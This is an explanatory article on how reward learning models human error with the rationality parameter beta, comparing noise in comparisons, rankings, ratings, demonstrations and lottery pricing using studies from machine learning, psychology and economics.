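# Human noise in comparisons, rankings, ratings and demonstrations, and what it does to reward learning

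## What is a noisy choice, and why does it matter to a machine that learns from people?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a robot or program uses people's behaviour and answers to work out what they want. Engineers use it because goals written by hand tend to leave something out. The machine has to find a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. Inferring that rule from behaviour or answers is called reward inference. But people make mistakes, such as picking the worse of two options or driving past the turning they meant to take, and a machine that treats every choice as intended will learn the mistakes too. Reward inference therefore needs a description of human error, and most methods use only a single number, the rationality parameter β (beta).

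Suppose Ruth wants a delivery robot to reach her house by the river path rather than the main road, even if that takes a few minutes longer. The robot can show her two routes and ask which is better (a comparison), show her five and ask her to put them in order (a ranking), or show her one and ask for a score from 1 to 10 (a rating). She can also drive the robot home herself while it records what she does (a demonstration). She wants the same thing in all four tasks, but she may make different mistakes in each.

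To treat these tasks alike, researchers identify the choice set for each one, meaning all the options Ruth could have picked. The choice set is two routes in the comparison and every route she could have driven in the demonstration.

### The softmax rule

The usual description of a noisy choice is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. If r(c) is the reward of option c, the probability that the person picks c is proportional to exp(β × r(c)):

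P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in the choice set]

Suppose the river path is worth one unit more to Ruth than the main road. With β = 0 she picks at random, so she chooses the river path 50% of the time. She chooses it 73% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 3. As β grows without limit, that share approaches 100%.

The probability of a correct choice depends only on the product of β and the gap in reward. A person with β = 1 also chooses correctly 95% of the time when the gap is three units, so under this rule people often confuse options of similar worth but seldom choose a much worse one. By contrast, the model that Christiano and colleagues fitted in their 2017 work on learning from human preferences assumes a fixed 10% chance that the person answers at random, however much better one option is. Doubling all the rewards and halving β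 leaves every probability unchanged, which is one reason why values of β from different tasks are hard to compare.

β determines how strongly an answer counts as evidence for the learner. Suppose the robot thinks Ruth is equally likely to prefer the river path or the main road, in either case by one unit. She picks the river path. Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by the probability of that answer if the hypothesis were true. If the robot assumes β = 1, its belief that she prefers the river path rises from 50% to 73%. If it assumes β = 3, the belief rises to 95%, and if it assumes β = 0, the belief stays at 50%.

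### How each task becomes a choice

For a comparison the softmax has just two terms in the denominator. This is the Bradley-Terry rule, after Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

A ranking is a series of such choices. Ruth picks the best of the five routes, then the best of the remaining four, and so on, and the probability of the whole order is the product of the probabilities of each choice. Statisticians call this the Plackett-Luce model. If her five routes are spaced one unit apart, a person with β = 1 gives the correct order about 20% of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 82% of the time. The chance of a mistake also depends on how many options there are. At β = 1, Ruth picks her favourite over the runner-up 73% of the time, but picks it out of all five only 64% of the time.

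Ratings fit less neatly. The number 7 is not a route and has no reward of its own, so a softmax over the rewards of the ten numbers would make no sense. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a method for learning one reward function from several kinds of feedback, use a standard tool from statistics, the ordered logit. The route gives rise to a noisy inner score, equal to its reward plus a random error. Cut-points divide the line of possible scores into bands, nine cut-points for ten ratings, and the person reports the band in which the score lands:

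P(rating k) = F(ψₖ − r) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − r)

Here ψₖ is the upper cut-point of band k, r is the reward of the route, and F is the logistic curve, F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). If the band for "7" runs from 1.5 to 2.5 and the route's reward is 2, the middle of the band, Ruth answers 7 only 24% of the time. If the random error shrinks to a third of its size, which corresponds to raising β from 1 to 3, the figure rises to 64%. The bands can differ in width, since one person may give many 7s and hardly any 10s. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. It trains the reward function to predict the rating itself and penalises the squared error, which treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 9 to 10.

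Demonstrations have two versions. In the first, Ruth makes one big choice among all the routes she could have driven, and the softmax runs over whole routes. The trouble, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out, is that where chance plays a part (a gate may be shut, a wheel may slip) nobody can select a whole route in advance. They therefore model a demonstration as a softmax over actions at each step:

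P(demonstration) = product over all steps of exp(β × Q(s, a)) / [sum of exp(β × Q(s, b)) over every action b]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, including both the immediate reward and the rewards that come later. Baur and colleagues compute Q as if the person acted perfectly from the next step on, whereas Ghosal and colleagues use a "soft" value that allows for further noisy choices.

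Small slips add up in this model. If Ruth passes ten junctions with two turnings at each, and the better turning is always worth one unit more, she drives the ideal route about 4% of the time with β = 1 and about 62% with β = 3. Even with β = 1, she would get nearly three in four single comparisons right.

### Where the rule came from

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that a person shown the same pair of objects twice may judge them differently. The objects were handwriting specimens, shades of grey and cylinders to be lifted. Thurstone concluded that the impression each object makes fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and that a judgement compares two of these fluctuating impressions. In Case V, the simplest version of the model, each object's impressions follow a bell curve, and all the curves have the same width.

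Luce (1959) started from a condition on the choices themselves, the Choice Axiom. Roughly, the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. The softmax satisfies this condition. For pairs, Luce's and Thurstone's theories make almost the same predictions. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that they become identical for choice sets of any size if Thurstone's bell curve is replaced with the double exponential distribution. Once people also choose among three options, this is the only distribution that makes the theories identical. The softmax therefore describes a person who adds an independent random amount from this distribution to the reward of each option and picks the largest total. A high β means that the random amounts are small. The Choice Axiom and a further postulate about rankings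 together yield the Plackett-Luce model, as Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen note in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*.

Economists adopted the same formula but interpreted the randomness differently. Daniel McFadden, recalling the work in Access Magazine, described drawing on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce around 1971 to predict how people travel. In a population with varied tastes, some people take the bus and others drive, and the probabilities reflect those differences even if nobody errs. McFadden's team forecast that San Francisco's new rail system, BART, would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden granted that the team was right partly for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport. The formula can thus fit well even when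 nobody has made a mistake, so a low β doesn't necessarily indicate human error.

Machine learning researchers came to the problem of noisy choice through demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function from behaviour, began by assuming perfect demonstrators. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem in terms of "observed, optimal behavior". Real behaviour is noisier. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a probabilistic model for driving data known to be noisy.

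By 2020, comparisons, corrections and several other kinds of feedback each had their own methods. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) brought them under one rule, which requires specifying the set of options the person chose from and the robot behaviour each option stands for. This takes almost no work for a comparison. It is less obvious when the person switches the robot off, but that person also had two options. Pressing the button stands for the robot stopping where it is, and leaving it alone stands for the robot carrying on, so pressing it amounts to a comparison between the two behaviours. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the choice set is implicit, as in a demonstration, the learner has to guess it and may guess wrong.

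The appendix to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* derives the softmax by assuming that a person settles for "good enough", so that their average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Of all the patterns of choice with that average reward, the softmax has the greatest entropy, meaning that it builds in the least further information. Each ε has its own β. If two options differ by one unit of reward, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.05 to β = 3. This is a good argument for using the softmax as a default when nothing else is known about the person, but it is not evidence that people actually err in this pattern.

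Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, and their formula allows each piece its own β. Suppose Ruth picks the river path in a comparison but then, at a junction, steers the robot towards the main road, and the two options differ by one unit of reward each time. If β is 3 for comparing and 1 for driving, a robot that started undecided ends up 88% sure that she prefers the river path. If the robot uses the same β for both, the two signals cancel and it stays undecided, so sharing one value can lose information.

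### Are demonstrations the noisier kind?

There are decent reasons to expect this. In a comparison, both options are in front of Ruth, and she only has to say which she likes better. To demonstrate, she has to come up with a good route out of all the possible ones and then carry it out. She may know what to do and still do it badly. Jeon and colleagues mention the difficulty of physically correcting a heavy and unintuitive robot, and a lagging joystick would cause similar trouble for a driver who knew exactly where to go.

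But the argument depends on the task being unfamiliar and the interface clumsy. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that comparisons are often easier, but they also say that demonstrations can be easier or harder depending on the task and the interface. For *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues learned route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers, who were doing their ordinary work in their own cars. People practise driving for years, but few practise answering questions about trajectories, so it is not obvious that these drivers would have been more consistent if asked to choose between pairs of lines on a map.

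Despite this, Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work often leaves β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or uses one fixed value for every kind of feedback. They put Jeon and colleagues in the second group, even though the formula Jeon and colleagues use allows separate values. With a single kind of feedback, leaving β out can be harmless, because the learner can rescale the rewards to make up for it. When two kinds of feedback inform the same reward function, rescaling can't correct for a difference in β between them, so leaving β out assumes that it is the same for Ruth's driving and her answers.

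More recent methods still tend to set β by hand. Metz and colleagues use an infinite β in their baseline experiments, meaning feedback without error, and then add noise. Baur and colleagues, who work with simulated people, use β = 5 for comparisons. For demonstrations they use 10 in simple grid worlds and 5 in their other environments, though they note that a learner could infer these values instead. A β of 5 represents a different amount of noise in comparisons than in demonstrations, because it multiplies the average reward per step in the first case and the value of everything still to come in the second.

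## When can noise in two different tasks be compared?

Suppose a researcher reports that Ruth's β is 2 for comparisons and 1 for demonstrations. Ruth may not be twice as careful when she compares. β converts reward into the odds of a choice, so its value depends on how the researcher measures reward. It also depends on which options the researcher counts and whether β applies to each turn or to the whole drive.

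### Reward has no natural unit

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so Ruth's β values of 2 and 1 could describe equally noisy choices, with reward measured in different units. Collecting more choices within one task could not separate β from the size of the rewards.

Choice modellers, who fit such formulas to surveys and market data, have known this for decades. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, explain it for logit models, the family that includes the softmax. Each data set has its own scale factor, which multiplies every preference weight and is smaller when the errors are more spread out. Two sets of weights can therefore differ because people want different things or because one group chose more erratically. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*,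 add that when researchers say they have set the scale to 1, they are only restating that they can estimate just the product of the scale and the weights.

Ratios are more useful. Suppose Ruth's comparisons imply a weight of 4 for a quiet route and −2 for every ten extra minutes, and her driving implies 2 and −1. Both weights are halved, so the trade-off between quiet and time is the same. If she wants the same thing in both tasks, her β was half as large when driving, whatever its actual value. If her driving had implied 2 and −2, the trade-off would have changed, which a difference in noise alone couldn't explain. *How Simple Hypothetical-Choice Experiments Can Be Utilized* (2016) uses pooled data in this way to estimate the relative scale of hypothetical and real choices of escape route.

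Choices alone don't even determine the sign of β. A person with β = −1 who wants the main road behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 who wants the river path. It is sensible to assume that β is positive, but that assumption about people doesn't come from the data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a more general result that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018. A learner that tries to infer from the same behaviour both what people want and how they fall short of it will always find some useless explanations that fit, even if it favours simple ones.

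### The number of options

Even when two tasks use the same units, the same β can produce different success rates. Suppose β = 1 and the best option is one unit better than each of the others. A person picks it 73% of the time from two options, 40% from five and 2.7% from 100. The odds of choosing it over any particular rival are always about 2.7 to 1, but the success rate falls because there are more rivals. To pick the best of 100 options 73% of the time, the person would need a β of about 5.6.

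Researchers have to guess the choice set of a demonstration, including which options count as separate. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people treat similar routes as separate options. They showed one group of people a map with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short paths around it, one on each side, and 47.5% chose the left path. A second group saw the same map with two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The softmax rule predicts that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. The group had only 37 people, so the 41% is a rough estimate, but its difference from 23% was statistically significant. People seem to have treated the three right-hand paths more or less as one option.

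This matters for β because every route through a city has many slight variations. If the researcher replaces each bad route with ten near-copies, a driver who avoids them all seems to have rejected ten times as many bad options, and the estimated β rises although the driving hasn't changed. Bobu and colleagues' model reduces this effect by giving an option less weight the more it resembles the others.

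The person may also not have considered every option on the list. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheap ones. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices. If the learner already knew that the shopper wanted cheap peanuts, it would attribute the purchase to noise and lower its estimate of β, even though the shopper chose the best packet they had seen. In simulations with randomly drawn choice sets, Freedman and colleagues found that assuming the wrong set usually didn't make the robot's behaviour worse (the median loss was zero), but in a few cases it made it much worse.

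### One action or a whole route

Someone who takes the right action 95% of the time at each step will complete a 25-step demonstration without a mistake only 28% of the time.

β itself can apply to each action or to the whole route. The two versions agree if every turning adds its own reward and has no effect on what comes later. But suppose that turning left leads to a single route and turning right leads to three, all four equally good. A softmax over whole routes gives each route a 25% chance, so Ruth goes left 25% of the time. A softmax over actions, with each action valued as if she drove perfectly afterwards, treats the turnings as tied, so she goes left 50% of the time. This holds for any β, and a value fitted with one formula needn't suit the other. Averaging matters too. On a 25-step route, a β of 5 applied to the average reward per step is the same as a β of 0.2 applied to the total.

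If people answer comparisons almost perfectly but demonstrate badly, that isn't enough to show that β differs between the two tasks. In the formulas that Ghosal and colleagues use, β multiplies the reward of a whole route in a comparison but the value of one action in a demonstration. Suppose Ruth has β = 1 in both tasks and drives past ten junctions, where each wrong turn lowers the reward by one unit. She takes 2.7 wrong turns on average. If the robot then shows her a perfect route beside one with three wrong turns, about as many as she takes herself, she picks the perfect one 95% of the time.

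### Other ways to measure noise

Researchers can instead count mistakes, add up the reward people lose through them, or ask the same question twice. The table gives these measures for an imaginary person whose β is 1 throughout. In the last row, the answer is a whole route.

| Task | Best answer given | Average reward lost | Loss as a share of the loss from guessing | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
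| Two options, one unit apart | 73% | 0.27 | 54% | 61% |
| Two options, five units apart | 99% | 0.03 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 options, the best one unit ahead | 2.7% | 0.97 | 98% | 1% |
| Ten junctions, one unit at stake at each | 4% | 2.7 | 54% | 0.7% |

An error rate is easy to understand, but it counts a slightly worse route and a disastrous one as the same mistake, and it depends heavily on how hard the questions were. The reward lost accounts for the size of mistakes, but it can only be calculated when the goal is known, and it grows with the length of the task. Dividing the reward lost by the loss from guessing corrects for length, which is why the results for the ten junctions and the single choice are both 54%. This division doesn't correct for the number of options or the gaps between them.

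Self-consistency is attractive because it can be measured without knowing what the person wants. But the shopper who overlooks the cheap peanuts may do so every week and score 100%. A driver who alternates between two equally good routes will score badly, even though neither choice is a mistake.

Regret, the true reward lost by acting on what the learner inferred, is closest to what the robot's owner cares about. But it also depends on the learner's method and the questions it asked, so it doesn't measure human noise alone. Papers also define regret differently. Ghosal and colleagues measure the loss against the best possible behaviour under the true reward function. Freedman and colleagues instead measure it against what the robot would have done if it had known the right choice set, so their regret can be negative.

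β hides all the differences in the table, but it is the number that the learner's formula needs. The practical answer is to report it together with an error rate or a loss, and with enough detail about the task for a reader to convert one into the other.

The simulations by Metz and colleagues show how hard it is to make noise equal across tasks, even when researchers try to. They gave six kinds of feedback a common noise setting, which they also call β, although their β is larger when there is more noise. At a setting of 0.1, the random error added to a rating has a standard deviation of one point on the ten-point scale. In a demonstration, the same setting shifts positions and actions by about a tenth of their usual spread. These errors may reduce reward by very different amounts, since a small steering error matters more on a narrow bridge than on a wide road. Metz and colleagues recommend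 studies with people to find suitable values for each kind of feedback.

### What a fair comparison needs

The same people should do both tasks for the same goal. The researcher should know that goal, measure reward in the same units in both tasks, and state the choice set and whether β applies to actions or whole routes.

It matters that the same people do both tasks, because people differ widely in accuracy. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the right answer was known. Fitted values of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants, so with a gap of one level the least accurate participant was right about 61% of the time and the most accurate about 94%. If one group had done the comparisons and another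 the demonstrations, a difference in β that large between the tasks could have come from who was in each group.

The goal has to be known because otherwise an odd route could be either a mistake or an unusual preference. Telling people what to aim for doesn't entirely solve this. Bobu and colleagues asked for short paths that avoided the obstacle, but recognised that participants might also have preferences of their own, such as for one side. They included the two-path group to measure those preferences.

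Ghosal and colleagues came reasonably close to a fair comparison in a small study. Seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known goals. But the demonstrations were deliberately made hard, with controls that behaved as if the ground were slippery. Any extra noise in them could come from those controls, so the study doesn't show whether demonstrating is noisier in general.

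### The same people in different tasks

Psychologists have larger data sets, though for learning tasks. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In one, participants learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred. In another, they looked for gold in two boxes, and the box that paid out changed without warning. Average noise, measured as 1/β, was 0.095 with the butterflies and 0.33 with the boxes (β of roughly 10 and 3). Fitted values varied more between tasks than between people within a task.

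Part of this "noise" was probably sensible exploration. When the gold may have moved, it is useful to try the other box now and then, but the model treats these choices as random. Eckstein and colleagues therefore call the parameter "noise/exploration".

People who were noisier than others in one task tended, slightly, to be noisier in another. Eckstein and colleagues adjusted for age and used noise in one task to predict noise in another. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the link was 0.28 between the butterflies and the boxes, 0.19 between the butterflies and a third task, which involved remembering the right button for each picture, and close to zero between the boxes and the buttons. To check whether imprecise estimates explained these weak links, they simulated learners with identical settings in every task. The human correlations for noise were lower than the simulated ones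 in two of the three pairs of tasks, which means that much of the mismatch was real and not a result of imprecise estimates.

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, found much the same with 548 adults and five tasks. Among the parameters that play the role of β, the strongest correlation between two tasks was 0.23, or 0.35 after allowing for measurement error. When 115 of the participants repeated the tasks two weeks later, a similar analysis gave an average correlation of 0.64 between the two sessions across all the parameters, though one task was much less reliable. People are therefore much more consistent within a task than across tasks. If Ruth answers comparisons more consistently than most people, that is only a weak reason to expect her to drive more steadily too, and we can't estimate her β for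 driving from her β for comparisons. None of these tasks involved rating options or demonstrating a skill, so the correlation for those could be higher or lower.

### Is there one noise level per task?

Even within a task, β can change with the circumstances. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) reports that people's estimated β in a learning task fell when the outcomes became noisier. Tiredness might also lower it.

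Xing argues that in comparisons β should vary from question to question, because people have limited attention. The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people stop checking when more information would cost them more than it is worth. Xing's formula for a comparison is:

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (worth of A − worth of B)

An option's worth here means the person's judgement of it after full reflection. β is specific to the question, and it halves if checking takes twice as much effort. η is a pull towards one option for reasons unrelated to its worth, such as coming first or having a familiar format.

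A comparison can be hard because the options are close in quality or because the difference is hard to see. Suppose 55% of readers prefer one essay to another. The essays may be almost equally good, with a quality gap of 0.2 and β = 1. Or one may be far worse because it rests on an invented quotation that would take an hour to check, with a gap of 2 and β = 0.1. A learner that assumes β = 1 will estimate a gap of 0.2 in both cases, and so will treat the invented quotation as a minor flaw.

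A Bradley-Terry model with a single β can get the order wrong even when most readers are right about every pair. For example, suppose three essays, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0. Readers prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious beside B. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 120 votes in all and B wins 128, so the model ranks B first.

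Xing looked for traces of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two language models' answers. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, no set of scores could reproduce 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The excess was statistically significant, but ignoring it lost only about 0.003 bits per vote. Xing acknowledges that it could also come from pooling different voters and questions. So a single β was slightly wrong for these votes. This result is somewhat reassuring for ordinary questions, but it is little evidence about hidden flaws, which may mislead most voters in the same direction and leave the scores perfectly consistent.

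A β for comparisons is therefore best understood as an average over a particular set of questions. An estimate from short, simple essays will probably be too high for long technical ones. The same applies to demonstrations, since a driver may be steady on an open road but erratic in a car park.

Response times might help to separate close questions from those where the difference is hidden. In the experiment with tilted bars, participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. The time taken gave a little information about the size of the gap, whereas a single choice gave almost none. But participants were judging angles, and nothing was concealed from them. A reader who misses the invented quotation may answer quickly because the choice looks easy.

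## Are people more consistent when comparing than when rating?

If Ruth scores the river path 8 and the main road 5, the robot learns which route she prefers and roughly by how much, so two scores seem to give it more information than one comparison. If people compared options by scoring both in their heads and picking the higher score, asking them to compare could never give a more accurate order than asking for the scores. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data can't add information to it. But people may compare in some other way, and then this limit wouldn't apply.

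### Seven tasks, scored or compared

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers to one of two versions. In the scoring version, workers answered every question with a number. In the comparing version, they saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. Each worker earned 20 cents.

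Five of the tasks had correct answers. Workers estimated how much of a box a circle filled, the ages of people in photographs, the distances between pairs of American cities, the frequencies of piano notes, and the number of misspelled words in a paragraph. In the other two tasks, which had no correct answers, workers rated taglines for a product and how relevant each image was to a search for "Internet".

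Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons so that they could compare the two versions directly. Guessing that one person was 34 and the next was 41 counted as picking the second person as older. A tie counted as half an error. For the taglines and the search results, they measured how often workers disagreed with each other, so those figures aren't error rates in the usual sense.

A year later, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gave a second set of figures for what appear to be the same experiments. Each cell below gives the result for comparing, then for scoring. The times are medians for the whole task.

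| Task | Error, 2014 paper | Error, 2015 paper | Time, 2014 paper | Time, 2015 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s | 31 s / 70 s |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 305 s | 84 s / 144 s |
| Piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s | 66 s / 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 s / 525 s | 316 s / 525 s |
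| Search results (disagreement) | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s | 105 s / 185 s |
| Taglines (disagreement) | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s | 251 s / 342 s |

In the 2014 figures, comparing did better than scoring in all seven tasks, with a 29-point margin for city distances. In the 2015 figures, that margin is three points, and scoring did slightly better for the taglines. The main text of the later paper doesn't explain the changes.

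*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) tested whether direct comparisons and converted scores follow the same pattern in six of these data sets. It found stronger evidence of a difference for the ages, search results and taglines than for the more objective tasks, which included the distances. If scoring had raised the error for distances from 17% to 46%, the evidence of a difference should have been especially strong for that task, so the test favours the revised figure of 20%.

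However, in both papers, Shah and colleagues also pooled the distance scores of five workers at a time and compared the resulting order with the true one. The average rank correlation was only 0.085, so about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. A few wild guesses can distort an average, so this could have happened even if most workers ordered most pairs correctly. The 46% is therefore weak evidence about individual workers, and the 20% still seems more likely.

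Each version had about 50 workers, so gaps of three or four points, such as those for the ages and the revised distances, could easily be chance. The circles are the clearest case in favour of comparing.

Comparing was also faster in every task, taking 44% to 73% as long as scoring in the revised figures. But a worker who sees ten photographs as five pairs gives five answers instead of ten. If Shah and colleagues paired the questions this way, much of the difference in time came from asking for fewer answers.

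### One error or two?

An error rate can be converted into a value of β with the Bradley-Terry rule, if we assume that every pair differs by the same amount and that all workers are equally noisy. Taking that amount as one unit:

β = ln[(1 − error rate) / error rate]

For city distances, the 17% error in comparing gives a β of 1.6 and the 46% error in scoring gives 0.16, so workers would seem to be ten times noisier when they score. With the revised scoring error of 20%, β for scoring is 1.4 and the difference almost disappears. For the circles, the revised figures give a β of 2.8 for comparing and 1.6 for scoring. The simplification is a big one, since some pairs of cities are much easier to order than others. But both versions used the same questions, so it should distort the ratio between the βs less than the βs themselves.

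Even a ratio above 1 doesn't show that one score is noisier than one comparison, because converting a pair of scores into a comparison combines two errors. If those errors are independent and equally large, their difference has a spread √2 (about 1.4) times that of either one. Converted scores will therefore look worse than comparisons even when a single score is as noisy as a single comparison.

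The third column below shows the error rate we would expect from converted scores if one score were as noisy as one comparison. The higher figure in each range is for pairs that all have the same gap between their two items, and the lower figure is for gaps that follow a bell curve.

| Task | Comparing | Expected from scores | Observed from scores (2015 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 8–14% | 17% |
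| Ages | 13% | 17–21% | 17% |
| City distances | 17% | 22–25% | 20% |
| Piano notes | 20% | 25–28% | 29% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 43% | 42% |

The doubled error is enough to explain the whole gap for ages, distances and spelling, and nearly all of it for the piano notes. Only for the circles is a clear part of the gap unexplained, and some of that could come from ties, which are impossible in the comparing version.

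The relevant calculation depends on how the noise level will be used. To learn which of two routes Ruth prefers, one comparison is more accurate than two scores, because each score has its own error. But in the formulas that reward learners use, β describes the error in a difference when a person compares, and the error in a single inner score when they rate. Using one β in both formulas assumes that a single score is as noisy as a comparison, which would have been roughly right for four of these five tasks.

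### Choosing lotteries and pricing them

Economists have a similar problem. They can ask people which of two lottery tickets they prefer, or how much each ticket is worth to them. The price they give is a kind of rating, with the advantage that it is measured in money.

*Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences* (Hey, Morone and Schmidt, 2007) compared four such methods with the same 24 people at the University of York. Each person came to five sessions on different days and judged 28 pairs of lotteries with prizes of £0, £10, £30 and £40. At the end, the researchers picked one question at random and played it out for real. Participants earned £34.17 on average, so they had a reason to take care.

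On three occasions, participants chose between the two lotteries in each pair. They also priced all 56 lotteries in three ways:

- **Willingness to pay.** They stated the most they would pay for the lottery in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.
- **Willingness to accept.** They imagined owning the lottery and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. The lowest offer won, and the seller received the second-lowest.
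- **Certainty equivalent.** They stated the sum that they would find exactly as good as the lottery. The computer then drew a random sum. If it was at least as large as the stated one, they received it, and otherwise they played the lottery.

All three methods are meant to make answering honestly the best strategy. In the auction, for example, a lower bid doesn't reduce the price the winner pays, but it increases the risk of losing a lottery worth buying.

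Hey and colleagues fitted one risk attitude to all of each person's answers, and a separate amount of noise for each method. For choices, the noise is a random error in the difference in value between the two lotteries, and for prices it is a random error in the price. Both amounts are standard deviations in pounds. They also allowed for a systematic bias in the prices, which they measured at stated prices of £0 and £40 as the person's estimated true value minus the stated price.

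| Method | Mean noise | Median noise | Bias at £0 | Bias at £40 | Correct order when values differ by £3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two lotteries | £3.59 | £1.70 | – | – | 96% |
| Certainty equivalent | £3.78 | £3.36 | −£0.32 | −£1.37 | 76% |
| Willingness to accept | £4.04 | £3.74 | £3.03 | −£1.20 | 78% |
| Willingness to pay | £4.41 | £4.88 | £7.97 | £3.74 | 72% |

The medians, including the last column, come from the estimates that Hey and colleagues list for each participant. The mean noise is only slightly lower for choices than for prices, because three participants with very noisy choices raise the average. For the typical participant, a single price was two to three times as noisy as a choice. The figure for prices is the error in one price, so the difference can't come from counting two errors. Ranking two lotteries by their prices makes the difference even larger.

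These estimates convert fairly directly into β because they are in pounds. Noise of £1.70 in a choice corresponds to a β of about 1 per pound. If the learner instead infers the choice from two prices stated by the same person, β is between about 0.25 and 0.36 per pound.

The bias in willingness to pay is large. Participants bid several pounds less than the lotteries seem to have been worth to them, although underbidding brought no advantage. If Ruth takes £5 off every price, her prices stay in the correct order, but a learner that treats them as her true values will underestimate how much she values each item.

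### Who priced more steadily than they chose?

Choice was the least noisy method for 14 of the 22 people with estimates. Hey and colleagues left out two participants who answered every question, under every method, exactly as if they had calculated the average payout. They also left one person out of the mean for choice, because that person's estimated noise was £95,958, which means the model couldn't explain their choices. The advantage of choice over willingness to pay was significant at the 5% level, but its advantage over the other two pricing methods was significant only at the 10% level.

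In the individual estimates, choice was the least noisy method for all 13 participants who were clearly averse to risk, but for only one of the nine who were roughly neutral about risk or liked it. Five of the other eight valued lotteries at close to their average payout and priced them very steadily. They may have set their prices by calculating that average, which would make pricing easy and nearly free of error.

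The model may also be wrong about these people, because it assumes that a person has the same attitude to risk when choosing as when pricing. Someone who priced gambles at their average payoff but avoided risk when choosing would seem to choose erratically, even if they avoided risk consistently. Hey and colleagues tested for such differences and couldn't reject the hypothesis that the attitudes were the same, but with so few people this is only weak evidence that they were.

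The study meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, since the same people did every task with the same lotteries and the noise has a common unit. But it lacks a known goal, so Hey and colleagues had to infer each lottery's worth to a person from the same answers whose noise they were measuring. The published version, *Noise and bias in eliciting preferences* (2009), repeats the analysis with a second theory of how people weigh risks and again finds that choice is generally the least noisy method. It also advises using preferences only in the context in which they were elicited.

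### Why prices are hard

Participants priced each lottery only once by each method, so if someone misjudged a certain type of lottery in the same way every time, the model could have counted that as noise. More recent evidence suggests that this happens. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, asked 252 people to value four pairs of lotteries. The lotteries in each pair had the same average payout, but one offered a smaller prize with a better chance. In one pair, the safer lottery was a 20% chance of $3 and the riskier one a 2% chance of $30.

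Participants valued the lotteries in four ways. They stated how large a prize would be equally good if it came with a 20% chance, and then with a 50% chance. They also stated what chance of winning $30 would be equally good, and what chance of winning $40. If errors were random and cancelled out on average, all four methods should have produced the same order. Instead, each produced a different pattern:

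| Valued in terms of | When the riskier lottery is a long shot | When the two lotteries are similar |
|---|---|---|
| A prize with a 20% chance | Riskier lottery valued more | Safer lottery valued more |
| A chance of $30 | Safer valued more | Riskier valued more |
| A prize with a 50% chance | Riskier valued more | Riskier valued more |
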